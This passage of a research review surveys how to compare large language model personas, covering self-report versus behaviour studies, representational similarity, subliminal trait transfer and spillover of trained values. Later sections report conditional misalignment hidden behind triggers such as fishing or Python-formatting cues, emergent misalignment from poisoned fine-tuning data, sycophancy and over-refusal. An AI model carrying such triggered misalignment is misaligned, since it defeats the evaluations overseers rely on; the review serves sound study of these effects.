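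Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, profiled the broad traits of 18 models. They gave each model 21 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 score the replies against written criteria. One prompt, which tests for sycophancy, states that the Earth is flat and asks for help planning a drone flight to the "ice wall" of Antarctica. The judge also assigned each model one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Of the 18 models, 16 were ISTJ or ESTJ, both of which describe someone factual, logical and organised. These 16 models came from many developers, so models can seem alike in character without a common lineage.

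However, the type is too coarse to show whether two personas are alike. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were both ESTJ, but they scored 1.00 and 0.25 on resistance to sycophancy, where 1 means always correcting the user's false claim. Claude's score may be biased because Claude was also the judge, although Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.00 as well. Comparing only the types would miss this difference between Claude and Grok, which a user might notice after making a single false claim.

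## Do answers to one set of questions predict answers to another?

A divergence between two personas' answers covers only the questions they were asked, so we have to infer the rest of their behaviour. Suppose two assistants give the same answers to 100 questions about honesty. We can conclude from this that both would warn a customer about a faulty product only if answers to such questions predict that kind of behaviour.

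Answers can help compare two personas even if they don't predict behaviour exactly. If both personas overstate their honesty by the same amount, equal answers still suggest equal behaviour. The comparison fails when the link between answers and behaviour differs between the personas.

### Self-reports and behaviour

The easiest set of questions to run is a personality questionnaire. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (*The Personality Illusion*, 2025) gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested the same models on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model was told that some of the 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user stated the opposite view. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence in its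 factual answers was accurate and consistent.

Psychologists know how these traits and behaviours go together in people. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' scores followed the same pattern. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, against 50% expected by chance. No trait's links matched the human direction reliably more often than chance. Agreeableness came closest, at 62%, and neuroticism was lowest, at 45%. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3 235B was reliably above chance, at 82%.

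This test was harsh in that every run of a model used its default assistant character, with only small changes to the system prompt and sampling randomness, so a questionnaire had little difference in character to detect. Han and colleagues then created a difference by prompting the models to be agreeable, and tested how well various scores predicted whether the prompt was in use. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was in use by about 37 to 81, depending on the style of prompt. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 0.95 to 1.38. A self-regulation prompt likewise changed the self-reports but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

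One could object that a kind person can keep their moral views when someone disagrees. Even in people, broad traits predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour before testing it. For example, a model rated whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than rating "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In people, stated intentions like this correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

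The team ran each test twice, once with the questions and the task in the same conversation and once in separate conversations. The last column below shows how well a model's behaviour in one version predicted its behaviour in the other.

| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
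| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Avoiding implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same conversation. The specific questions predicted behaviour better, but for sycophancy the link disappeared once the model could no longer see its earlier answers. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Oddly, the more strongly a model reported an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its implicit associations were, and this result was stable. A self-report can evidently be informative even when wrong, as long as it is wrong in a consistent direction.

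The direction of the link between self-reports and behaviour varies across models. When both were measured in the same conversation, the correlation for honesty averaged 0.67, but it was −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a more typical model both moved towards the same attitude to honesty, their behaviour would tend to move in opposite directions. When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall. Having the models play 30 different characters made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the link for any of the other nine.

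These questionnaires came from human psychology, but models' self-reports matched their behavior poorly even on a questionnaire designed for language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their replies. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40.

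### The effect of a persona description

A researcher can avoid self-reports by measuring how a persona description changes a model's choices. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, did this for 57 attributes, including age, religion and risk tolerance. Each question offered two options, A and B, and concerned an opinion, a decision or a social judgement. They computed the log odds of A,

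z = log(probability of A) − log(probability of B)

under two descriptions that differ in one attribute, and took the difference. Suppose a model chooses a risky investment with probability 0.8 as a risk-taker and 0.6 as a cautious person. The log odds are log 4 = 1.39 and log 1.5 = 0.41, so the effect of risk tolerance on this question is 0.98.

Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a version with some or all of its post-training. They then looked for a rule that turns the base model's effect x into the trained model's effect y. The simplest rule is

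y = g × x

with one multiplier g for everything. A richer rule has a separate multiplier for each attribute in each of the three domains, 171 in all. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, scoring 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than assuming no effect.

The single multiplier scored between 0.62 and 0.79 on the new questions. Separate multipliers raised the score by 0.031 in OLMo-3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5, but did not reliably help in the other five pairs. In OLMo-3, training strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three domains. A single multiplier can't capture both changes.

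So persona effects are partly predictable, though the test was fairly easy. The new questions came from the same three domains as the old ones, and both rules used the base model's reactions to the new questions.

Zhou and colleagues then took the 171 multipliers from one pair of models and applied them to another, adjusting only their overall size. In 40 of the 42 possible transfers, this did worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. Allowing a second adjustment removed the harm, but the median benefit was only 0.0003. They describe persona effects as predictable, but not in a way that carries over from one pair of models to another.

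One exception came from a more direct test, in which Zhou and colleagues predicted one trained model's persona effects from another trained model's effects on the same questions, using one multiplier for overall size. The median score was 0.47, well below what each model's own base version achieved. But for Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, which were both trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu's effects predicted Llama's with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.64 from the base model. In the opposite direction, the base model remained slightly better. The training multipliers did not transfer between models even when they shared a base. A shared base seems to help predict how a persona description will affect a model, but not how further training will change that effect.

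Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the persona prompt, multipliers learned from the old wording predicted worse than newly fitted ones in all six pairs tested. The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but only 0.15 to 0.63 once their shared average was removed. Raw cosines between personas are misleading for the same reason.

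Traits also lose much of their influence inside a longer description. In base models, a single trait statement added to a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. A probe of "you avoid risk" may therefore reveal little about a detailed character who has that trait among many others.

### From one topic to another

Mukherjee and colleagues found straight-line relationships between old and new topics, which suggests that fine-tuned personas can be easier to predict. They found these lines after applying the probit transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale, where rates have little room to move. A rise from 50% to 84% is about one unit on the probit scale, and so is a rise from 84% to 98%.

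The slope is how many percentage points the rate on the new topic rises for each point on the trained topic. Suppose two ways of training a model both produce unsafe advice about home repairs 16% of the time when 50% of the model's medical advice is unsafe. If the slopes are 0.63 and 0.37, the rates for home repairs will be about 46% and 34% when 98% of the medical advice is unsafe. The 16% starting rate is invented, but the slopes are the ones given earlier for training only the first three layers and only the last three.

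Most training choices move a model along the line without changing the line. In Qwen2.5 14B, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across the tested settings for weight decay, which discourages large weights. Training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights also changed the slope by at most 0.13. But training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all the layers.

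The slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons across five models and ten pairs of topics. In OLMo-3, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three. For sycophancy, though, the slope was about the same for the first three layers as for the last three.

Nobody yet knows why depth matters for unsafe advice. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. These results give little support to one possible explanation, that early layers hold a more general representation of harmfulness.

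These lines are roughly the same across models, unlike Zhou and colleagues' multipliers, probably because Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the overall rate of one strongly trained behaviour. That is much coarser than predicting the effects of 57 attributes on individual questions. A researcher still can't draw the line from medical answers alone. They also need measurements of both topics from several comparable models, and need to know whether the new model was trained in a similar way.

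### Different descriptions, similar answers

Two personas may give the same answers because the model has ignored most of their differences. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, politics, social class and hobbies, and had eight models play all of them. Each persona answered 44 personality questions, rated 131 ethical scenarios and introduced itself.

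To measure collapse on a question, they calculated how many answer options the personas effectively used:

effective options = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of personas that chose option i. If the personas are spread evenly over five options, the result is 5. If 90% choose one option and 10% choose another, it is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2.

| | Personality questions | Ethical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
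| People | 3.69 | not measured |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 1.36 | 4.27 |

CoSER-Llama, a model fine-tuned for role-play, chose the middle option for 84% of its answers to the personality questions, yet it had the widest range of the eight models on the ethical scenarios. Qwen3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with all 1,144 of its personas giving the same answer on 17 of the 131 scenarios. A researcher would conclude that CoSER-Llama's personas were nearly identical if they used only the personality questions, and that Qwen's were if they used only the ethical scenarios.

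A wide range of answers doesn't prove that the personas are distinct, though. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in ethical ratings in any model, so the differences between a conservative and a liberal persona had little to do with their politics. Some of the variation may be noise. When MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, introduced the same persona three times, the introductions differed almost as much as those of different personas.

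Answers can also exaggerate the difference between two personas. In Qwen3 32B, personas with high and low levels of a personality trait were 13.7 standard deviations apart on average, while psychologists consider a gap of 2 huge. On a personality questionnaire, that model follows the persona's description but exaggerates it. How alike two personas look also depends on which attributes differ between them, since the models' self-introductions mentioned a persona's gender 89% of the time but its social class only 23% of the time.

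### Choosing a probe set

Asking personas to act instead of describing themselves solves only part of the problem. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gave 56 models personality questionnaires and tests of risk-taking to separate their traits from response bias, the tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option whatever the question.

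Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 both to "I worry about things" and to "I keep my cool". The first answer suggests high neuroticism and the second suggests low neuroticism. With a midpoint of 3, we can separate the two influences:

trait = 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3

bias = (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1

The model is average in neuroticism and tends to agree with everything. A second model that answers 2 to both items has the same trait score and a bias of −1. If the probe set contained only items about worrying, the first model would score 4 and the second 2, and they would seem to have quite different characters.

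On the Big Five questionnaire, this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. The tests of risk-taking had the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear to prefer risk. Models' answers to the items in a test had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but close to zero when half were reversed. The bias was smaller in proprietary models, but still larger than in the average person. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the models lack stable dispositions or whether these tests are the wrong way to find them.

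A probe set also needs questions on which personas might differ. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of ten models on everyday scenarios. Even where people were split about evenly, the models agreed with one another more than 83% of the time. That agreement may be genuine, but it gives no reason to think any two of the models are especially alike.

How well one set of answers predicts another depends on the model's role as well as the topic. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares nine models' behavioural profiles when they make decisions for themselves, advise a user and carry out tasks. The correlation between one model's profiles in different roles averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Two personas that give the same advice could therefore act differently when they carry out the task themselves.

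Some dispositions carry over from one kind of question to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models more cautious than others in navigation also tended to be more cautious in medical triage and finance. Before anyone uses a probe set to compare two new personas, they need similar evidence, from other personas made in the same way, that answers to the probe set predict answers to other questions.

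The best-supported probe sets therefore sample actual choices in fresh conversations, reverse the options on half the questions, and cover several roles and topics. Even then, the results support conclusions only about the kinds of situation where someone has checked the prediction. Good results on financial risk, for example, wouldn't show whether either persona would lie to avoid being shut down.

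## Can two personas match in their outputs and differ inside, or the reverse?

Two personas could give the same answers to every possible question and still have very different activations, because different vectors can produce the same probabilities. Two personas can also look alike on an internal measure but behave differently, for example if the measure discards the information that distinguishes them.

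### Identical answers from different vectors

The last layer of a model turns a prompt x into a vector f(x), and each possible answer y has a vector g(y) of its own. The probability of an answer depends only on dot products:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all answers y′)

Now multiply every prompt vector by an invertible matrix A, and every answer vector by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A's transpose. The new dot product is

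(A f) · (A⁻ᵀ g) = fᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g = fᵀ g = f · g

All the dot products stay the same, so the probabilities do too, but the angles between prompt vectors can change. For example, let A turn (a, b) into (a + b, b). Then A⁻ᵀ turns (c, d) into (c, d − c). Suppose P and Q are the vectors for one question under two personas.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Persona P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Persona Q | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
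| Answer "yes" | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| P · "yes" | 2 | 2 |
| Q · "yes" | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine between P and Q | 0 | 0.71 |

The internal representations of personas P and Q look unrelated in the first model and fairly similar in the second. The two models still give the same answers as each other, whether they are playing P or Q, and they don't differ in any disposition.

A similar change is possible at earlier layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if the activations h become Ah and the next layer's weights W become WA⁻¹, then steering with Av has exactly the same effect as steering with v had before. Their derivation is for a simple layer, but transformers also rescale activations between layers, which rules out many choices of A.

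Within a single model, a persona vector can contain a component that later layers ignore, so two vectors that differ only in that component have the same effect. To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness. Automatic classifiers found almost no difference in the resulting text, but the model's raw scores for the next token did change. For truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 3B, the steering vector moved these scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. The later layers evidently didn't ignore the perpendicular vector.

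### Nearly identical answers

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every prompt, their last-layer vectors must be related by an invertible linear transformation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate this known result in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* The result requires that the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions and vary in all of them, and that there are more possible answers than dimensions. Language models usually have enough answers, with tens of thousands of tokens and only thousands of dimensions, but a yes-or-no probe set has only two, which is too few for the result to apply.

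The guarantee fails when the probabilities are merely close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that however small a Kullback-Leibler divergence we choose, there are two models at least that close whose vectors are not related by any linear change. Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Arrange the answer vectors around a circle, and put each prompt's vector closest to the vector for its preferred answer.
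2. Make a second model by shuffling the answers around the circle and moving the prompts with them. Both models still prefer the same answers, but they disagree about the runners-up, which are the neighbours on the circle.
3. Lengthen all the answer vectors. Both models become more certain, so the runners-up matter less to the divergence, but the two arrangements stay as different as before.

When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The two sets of prompt vectors never scored above 0.001 on a measure of how closely they are linearly related, where 1 is a perfect relation.

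Two image classifiers trained in the same way showed similar shuffling. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one, and between cars and horses in the other. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, but the divergence between them was about 1.1, so this example doesn't show that real models with a tiny divergence differ this much.

The divergence between two models' output distributions can be small even when the models differ greatly on rare answers. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 0.005 nats and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.001 nats, but each model gives one of the rare answers 19 times the probability that the other model does.

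Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose the log-likelihood variance distance, which compares log probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, and takes the largest mismatch. Under conditions slightly stricter than those above, if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001.

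*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a simpler measure, the root-mean-square distance between the models' logits. Logits are the raw scores f · g, shifted to average zero for each prompt. In the example with three answers, the log probabilities differ by 0, 2.94 and −2.94, so the logit distance is √(2.94² + 2.94²), or about 4.2.

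In another experiment, student classifiers were trained to copy a teacher that recognised both a bird's class and an attribute such as its crest colour. Students trained to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on the classes, but linear probes on their activations identified the attribute only slightly more often than the 1 in 33 expected by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the accuracy of the best probes came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

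A persona researcher could run into the same problem if two models gave nearly the same answers but a probe for honesty worked on only one of them. Whether the models' dispositions differ depends on whether the rare answers ever become common. An answer with a probability of 0.0019 appears about once in 500 samples, so most probe sets would miss it, but it might be the usual answer in another context. As with the one question about poison in a hundred, its share of the average is a poor guide to its importance.

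### Does internal similarity guarantee similar behaviour?

Two recent analyses seem to give opposite answers to this question, because they mean different things by function.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar on a task if each contains all the information about the answer that the other does. The representations are fully similar if this holds when the task is to reconstruct the input itself. Full similarity guarantees functional similarity on every other task, because the answer can be worked out from the input. But two representations can be functionally similar on a task without being fully similar, because they can keep everything relevant to the task and discard different irrelevant details.

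Their experiments are consistent with this. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers, training a simple translation in each direction and measuring how much accuracy remained. When two layers could be reconstructed from each other almost perfectly, the translations nearly always kept more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also kept that much accuracy. The proofs assume that an input always produces the same activations and that translations can be chained together.

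Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no other processing:

output = W₂ W₁ x

The hidden activations are W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes the hidden activations but not the output. This is the same freedom as in the table above. The hidden activations can also vary with inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels their effect. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to make a network's hidden activations form the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, without changing its predictions on the training images.

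Two networks can also match inside and differ in their outputs, because W₂ can change while W₁ stays the same. Suppose one hidden number measures how harmful a request is. One network could refuse when the number is high, and another could comply. Their hidden activations would be identical, with a CKA of 1, but their behaviour would be opposite. Almudévar and Ortega would call these networks functionally similar because a new final layer could read the same information from either. Braun and colleagues would call them different because they keep each network's own final layer. We should do the same when comparing personas, since a disposition is what the model would do, not what someone could train it to do.

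The results on identical answers are also consistent with this. Nielsen and colleagues treat two representations as equivalent if a linear change relates them, whereas RSA can give such a pair a low score. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, RSA reliably indicates function only if something restricts the hidden activations. For example, among the networks that solve a task, those that best tolerate random noise in their weights all have the same table of similarities. Selecting networks for tolerance of input noise or good performance on new data doesn't have this effect. If ordinary training favours tolerance of weight noise, that may help explain why separately trained language models arrange roles so similarly.

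Two personas in one model share all their weights, so if their activations at some layer were identical for every token of a conversation, everything the model computed afterwards would be identical too. If the personas behave differently, their activations can therefore match only partly, such as on average, at a single token or along one direction.

### Does a role-playing model believe its character?

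A model playing Charles Darwin may say that a luminiferous aether carries light. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's internal representation of truth also changes. They trained a linear probe to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They created 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B and applied the probe to false statements that each persona would have believed.

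With a system prompt alone, the model answered every question about its identity in character, but its representation of truth barely changed. The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning. In the behavioural tests, the researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then either told the model that many experts disagree or asked it a question whose answer depends on the claim.

| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
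|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer process that uses both a written description of the character's values and self-descriptions in the character's voice. The emergently misaligned model had no historical persona, so its figures come from different statements. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them. The behavioural figures also cover neutral topics.

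In this case, the personas differ in their dispositions as well as internally. A Darwin created from 300 answers and one created by character training might both assert that the aether exists, but the first will usually back down when someone objects. The model also defended statements with higher probe scores more often. Among statements that the personas should believe, it defended about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

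The probe doesn't fully explain the behaviour, though. Character training raised the probe's score less than half as much as emergent misalignment did, but the model defended its claims about as often in both cases. Fine-tuning also changed the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. The cosine similarity between the old and new probes was 0.58 for the misaligned model and averaged 0.40 for character training, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They acknowledge that a truth probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

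Role-play can also have a larger internal effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B, including one in which an AI discusses whether it is conscious. They measured how well a factuality probe separated correct from incorrect answers. On basic science questions, the probe worked about as well after the conversation as before. On questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences (qualia), the probe's output reversed, and it scored as false the answer it had previously scored as factual. A science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

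The two studies used different probes, statements and ways of inducing a character, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. Lampinen and colleagues' result still suggests that a long conversation can change how a persona represents truth on the topic under discussion. A researcher who tested only general knowledge would miss this change.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

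In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in them refers to the trait. In the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with a system prompt about loving owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student that started from the same model and was fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls.

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students, one built on Qwen2.5 7B and one on Llama 3.1 8B, on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen2.5 7B model that had been told to love cats. After training, the Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

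Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference can transfer to a student model even without a shared starting point, so one isn't strictly necessary. They used families of small models that differ in only one or two respects, such as random starting weights or the order of training data. They counted a transfer as successful if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student.

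| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Successful transfers | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians cover only the successful transfers. In a second family, based on OLMo, transfer was also strongest within the same model, but sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the training data.

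The numbers contain a signal that a reader wouldn't recognise. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced each number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. With enough samples, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the teacher's number choices and an ordinary model's should therefore be above zero, but nobody could tell from it that the difference concerned an animal.

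Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on persona vectors. They measured two shifts in average activations:

teacher vector = activations with "You love cats" − activations with a neutral prompt

student vector = activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning

The cosine between the student and teacher vectors rose steadily as the student trained on the teacher's numbers, but it stayed around 0.1 for a student trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt. Adding the student vector to the original model gave it the preference, and reversing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference. When Blank and colleagues deleted the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, training on those numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

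On this account, a vector for loving cats makes the model more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student built on the same model can reproduce the number pattern by learning the vector, and so it acquires the love of cats as well. In a different model, the vector for loving cats affects the numbers differently, so training on these numbers is unlikely to produce it.

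Researchers disagree about some details. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning requires an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Tang, Anand and Paulo produced it without one by using a much higher learning rate. They also found that in Pythia, once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference, how well the teacher's vector steers the student no longer predicted transfer.

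The student's new preference is a real disposition, but testing the student only on number sequences would never reveal it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can also pass between copies of a model. A student got better at counting letters after training on answers to ordinary instructions from a teacher that had practised letter counting. But an internal change doesn't always produce a recognisable trait. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students learned those vectors just as they had learned the meaningful ones. The students got better at predicting the steered teacher's numbers but acquired no identifiable trait.

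### Misalignment behind a trigger

Fine-tuning can also give a model a disposition that ordinary questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model never gave a misaligned answer in 100 attempts per question. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it did so 4.3% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but 0% of the time to a user bored on a road trip.

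The gap was wider for a model trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Its misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions but rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove such effects.

Both models clearly have different dispositions from the original GPT-4o, but their misalignment on the standard questions is almost the same as the original's. The recipe model also matched the original's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

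Activations recorded on the standard questions might also miss the difference if the misaligned persona appears only when the prompt contains the cue. Dubiński and colleagues' results here are behavioural, so they don't settle whether this happens. Internal measures can help once someone knows roughly what to compare against. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies models whose training examples included an instruction that made the bad behaviour acceptable. This instruction, called an inoculation prompt, is meant to stop the behaviour from becoming the model's default. Other prompts can still bring the behaviour back, and they do so more strongly when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. This closeness predicted a prompt's effect better than comparisons of the text alone. A developer could use it to choose which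 prompts to test, but only if they still have the inoculation prompt.

### Does a difference without consequences count?

One could reply that two personas have the same character if they would behave the same way in every possible situation, whatever their internal differences. This follows from defining a persona as a profile of dispositions. It also resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute beliefs to a system because this helps predict its behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word "belief" in a similar sense.

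The reply is correct for the models related by the matrix A, which give the same answers to every prompt. It doesn't apply to the two Darwins, the student that loves cats or the model with the poisonous recipes, because each differs from its counterpart in some situation. Nobody can check every situation, so an internal difference may be a reason to look for a behavioural one.

It's less clear what to say about further training. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by two weights in turn. The first has weights of 1 and 4, and the second has weights of 2 and 2, so both multiply every input by 4. Now train each of them for one step, with an input of 1 and a target that is too high for both by the same amount. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight. If the constant of proportionality is 0.1, then

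first network: (1 + 0.4) × (4 + 0.1) = 5.74

second network: (2 + 0.2) × (2 + 0.2) = 4.84

The networks behaved identically, but the same further training changed the first about twice as much as the second. Two assistants that give the same answers to everything could likewise diverge after the same fine-tuning. We might not call this a difference in their present character, just as we wouldn't call one of two equally honest people less honest because she would be easier to corrupt. But a developer who plans to keep training an assistant has good reason to care about the difference, and no set of answers collected before the fine-tuning could reveal it.

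## Which kind of similarity predicts how training one trait changes others?

A developer who trains an assistant to be more cooperative usually wants the rest of its character to stay the same. But training one trait often changes others, an effect known as spillover. Spillover is a demanding test of similarity measures. If two traits are close together inside a model, training one should raise the other, and a good measure should predict this before anyone runs the training.

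Two large studies have run this test. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of turning a trait into a vector. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues) based its predictions mostly on behaviour. It also found only positive cosines between 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen.

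### Training one value at a time

Liu and colleagues started with 211 behaviours from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act. They kept those that have a clear opposite and can show up in a single reply, then removed duplicates. This left 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when false praise is tempting, or avoiding padding.

They trained each copy of a model on only one value, using four base models (Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and Qwen3 8B and 30B) and two training methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from pairs of answers to favour one over the other, with 4,000 pairs per value from existing datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate 5,000 synthetic answers that follow the value. Only 49 of the values had enough preference pairs, so each of the eight combinations of model and method produced a table with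 49 trained values and 66 measured ones.

To measure the values, the team generated 11,188 scenarios in which following one value means giving up another. In one, a gardener who has no time to check local advice demands a yes or no on whether to prune roses before the first frost. A confident answer avoids hedging but may overstate what the model knows. A judge model scored how well each reply followed a value. The tested model's adherence to a value, from 0 to 1, is its average score over all the scenarios involving that value.

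Suppose adherence to value B is a before training on value A, and a′ afterwards. The generalisation score is

G(A, B) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises

G(A, B) = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

For example, suppose training a model to avoid padding raises its adherence to honest feedback from 0.6 to 0.7. The score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap to 1. If adherence had instead fallen to 0.45, the score would have been −0.15/0.6 = −0.25.

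The average score on the trained value ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the model and method. The changes on the other values were smaller but still considerable. For Qwen3 8B trained with DPO, the average score was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average size of the change on the other values was 0.18.

### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these tables from information available before training. They represented each value as a vector in five ways:

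1. **Description.** A sentence encoder turns the value's written definition into a vector.
2. **Example behaviour.** The same encoder embeds answers that follow the value and answers that oppose it, and the vector is the average difference.
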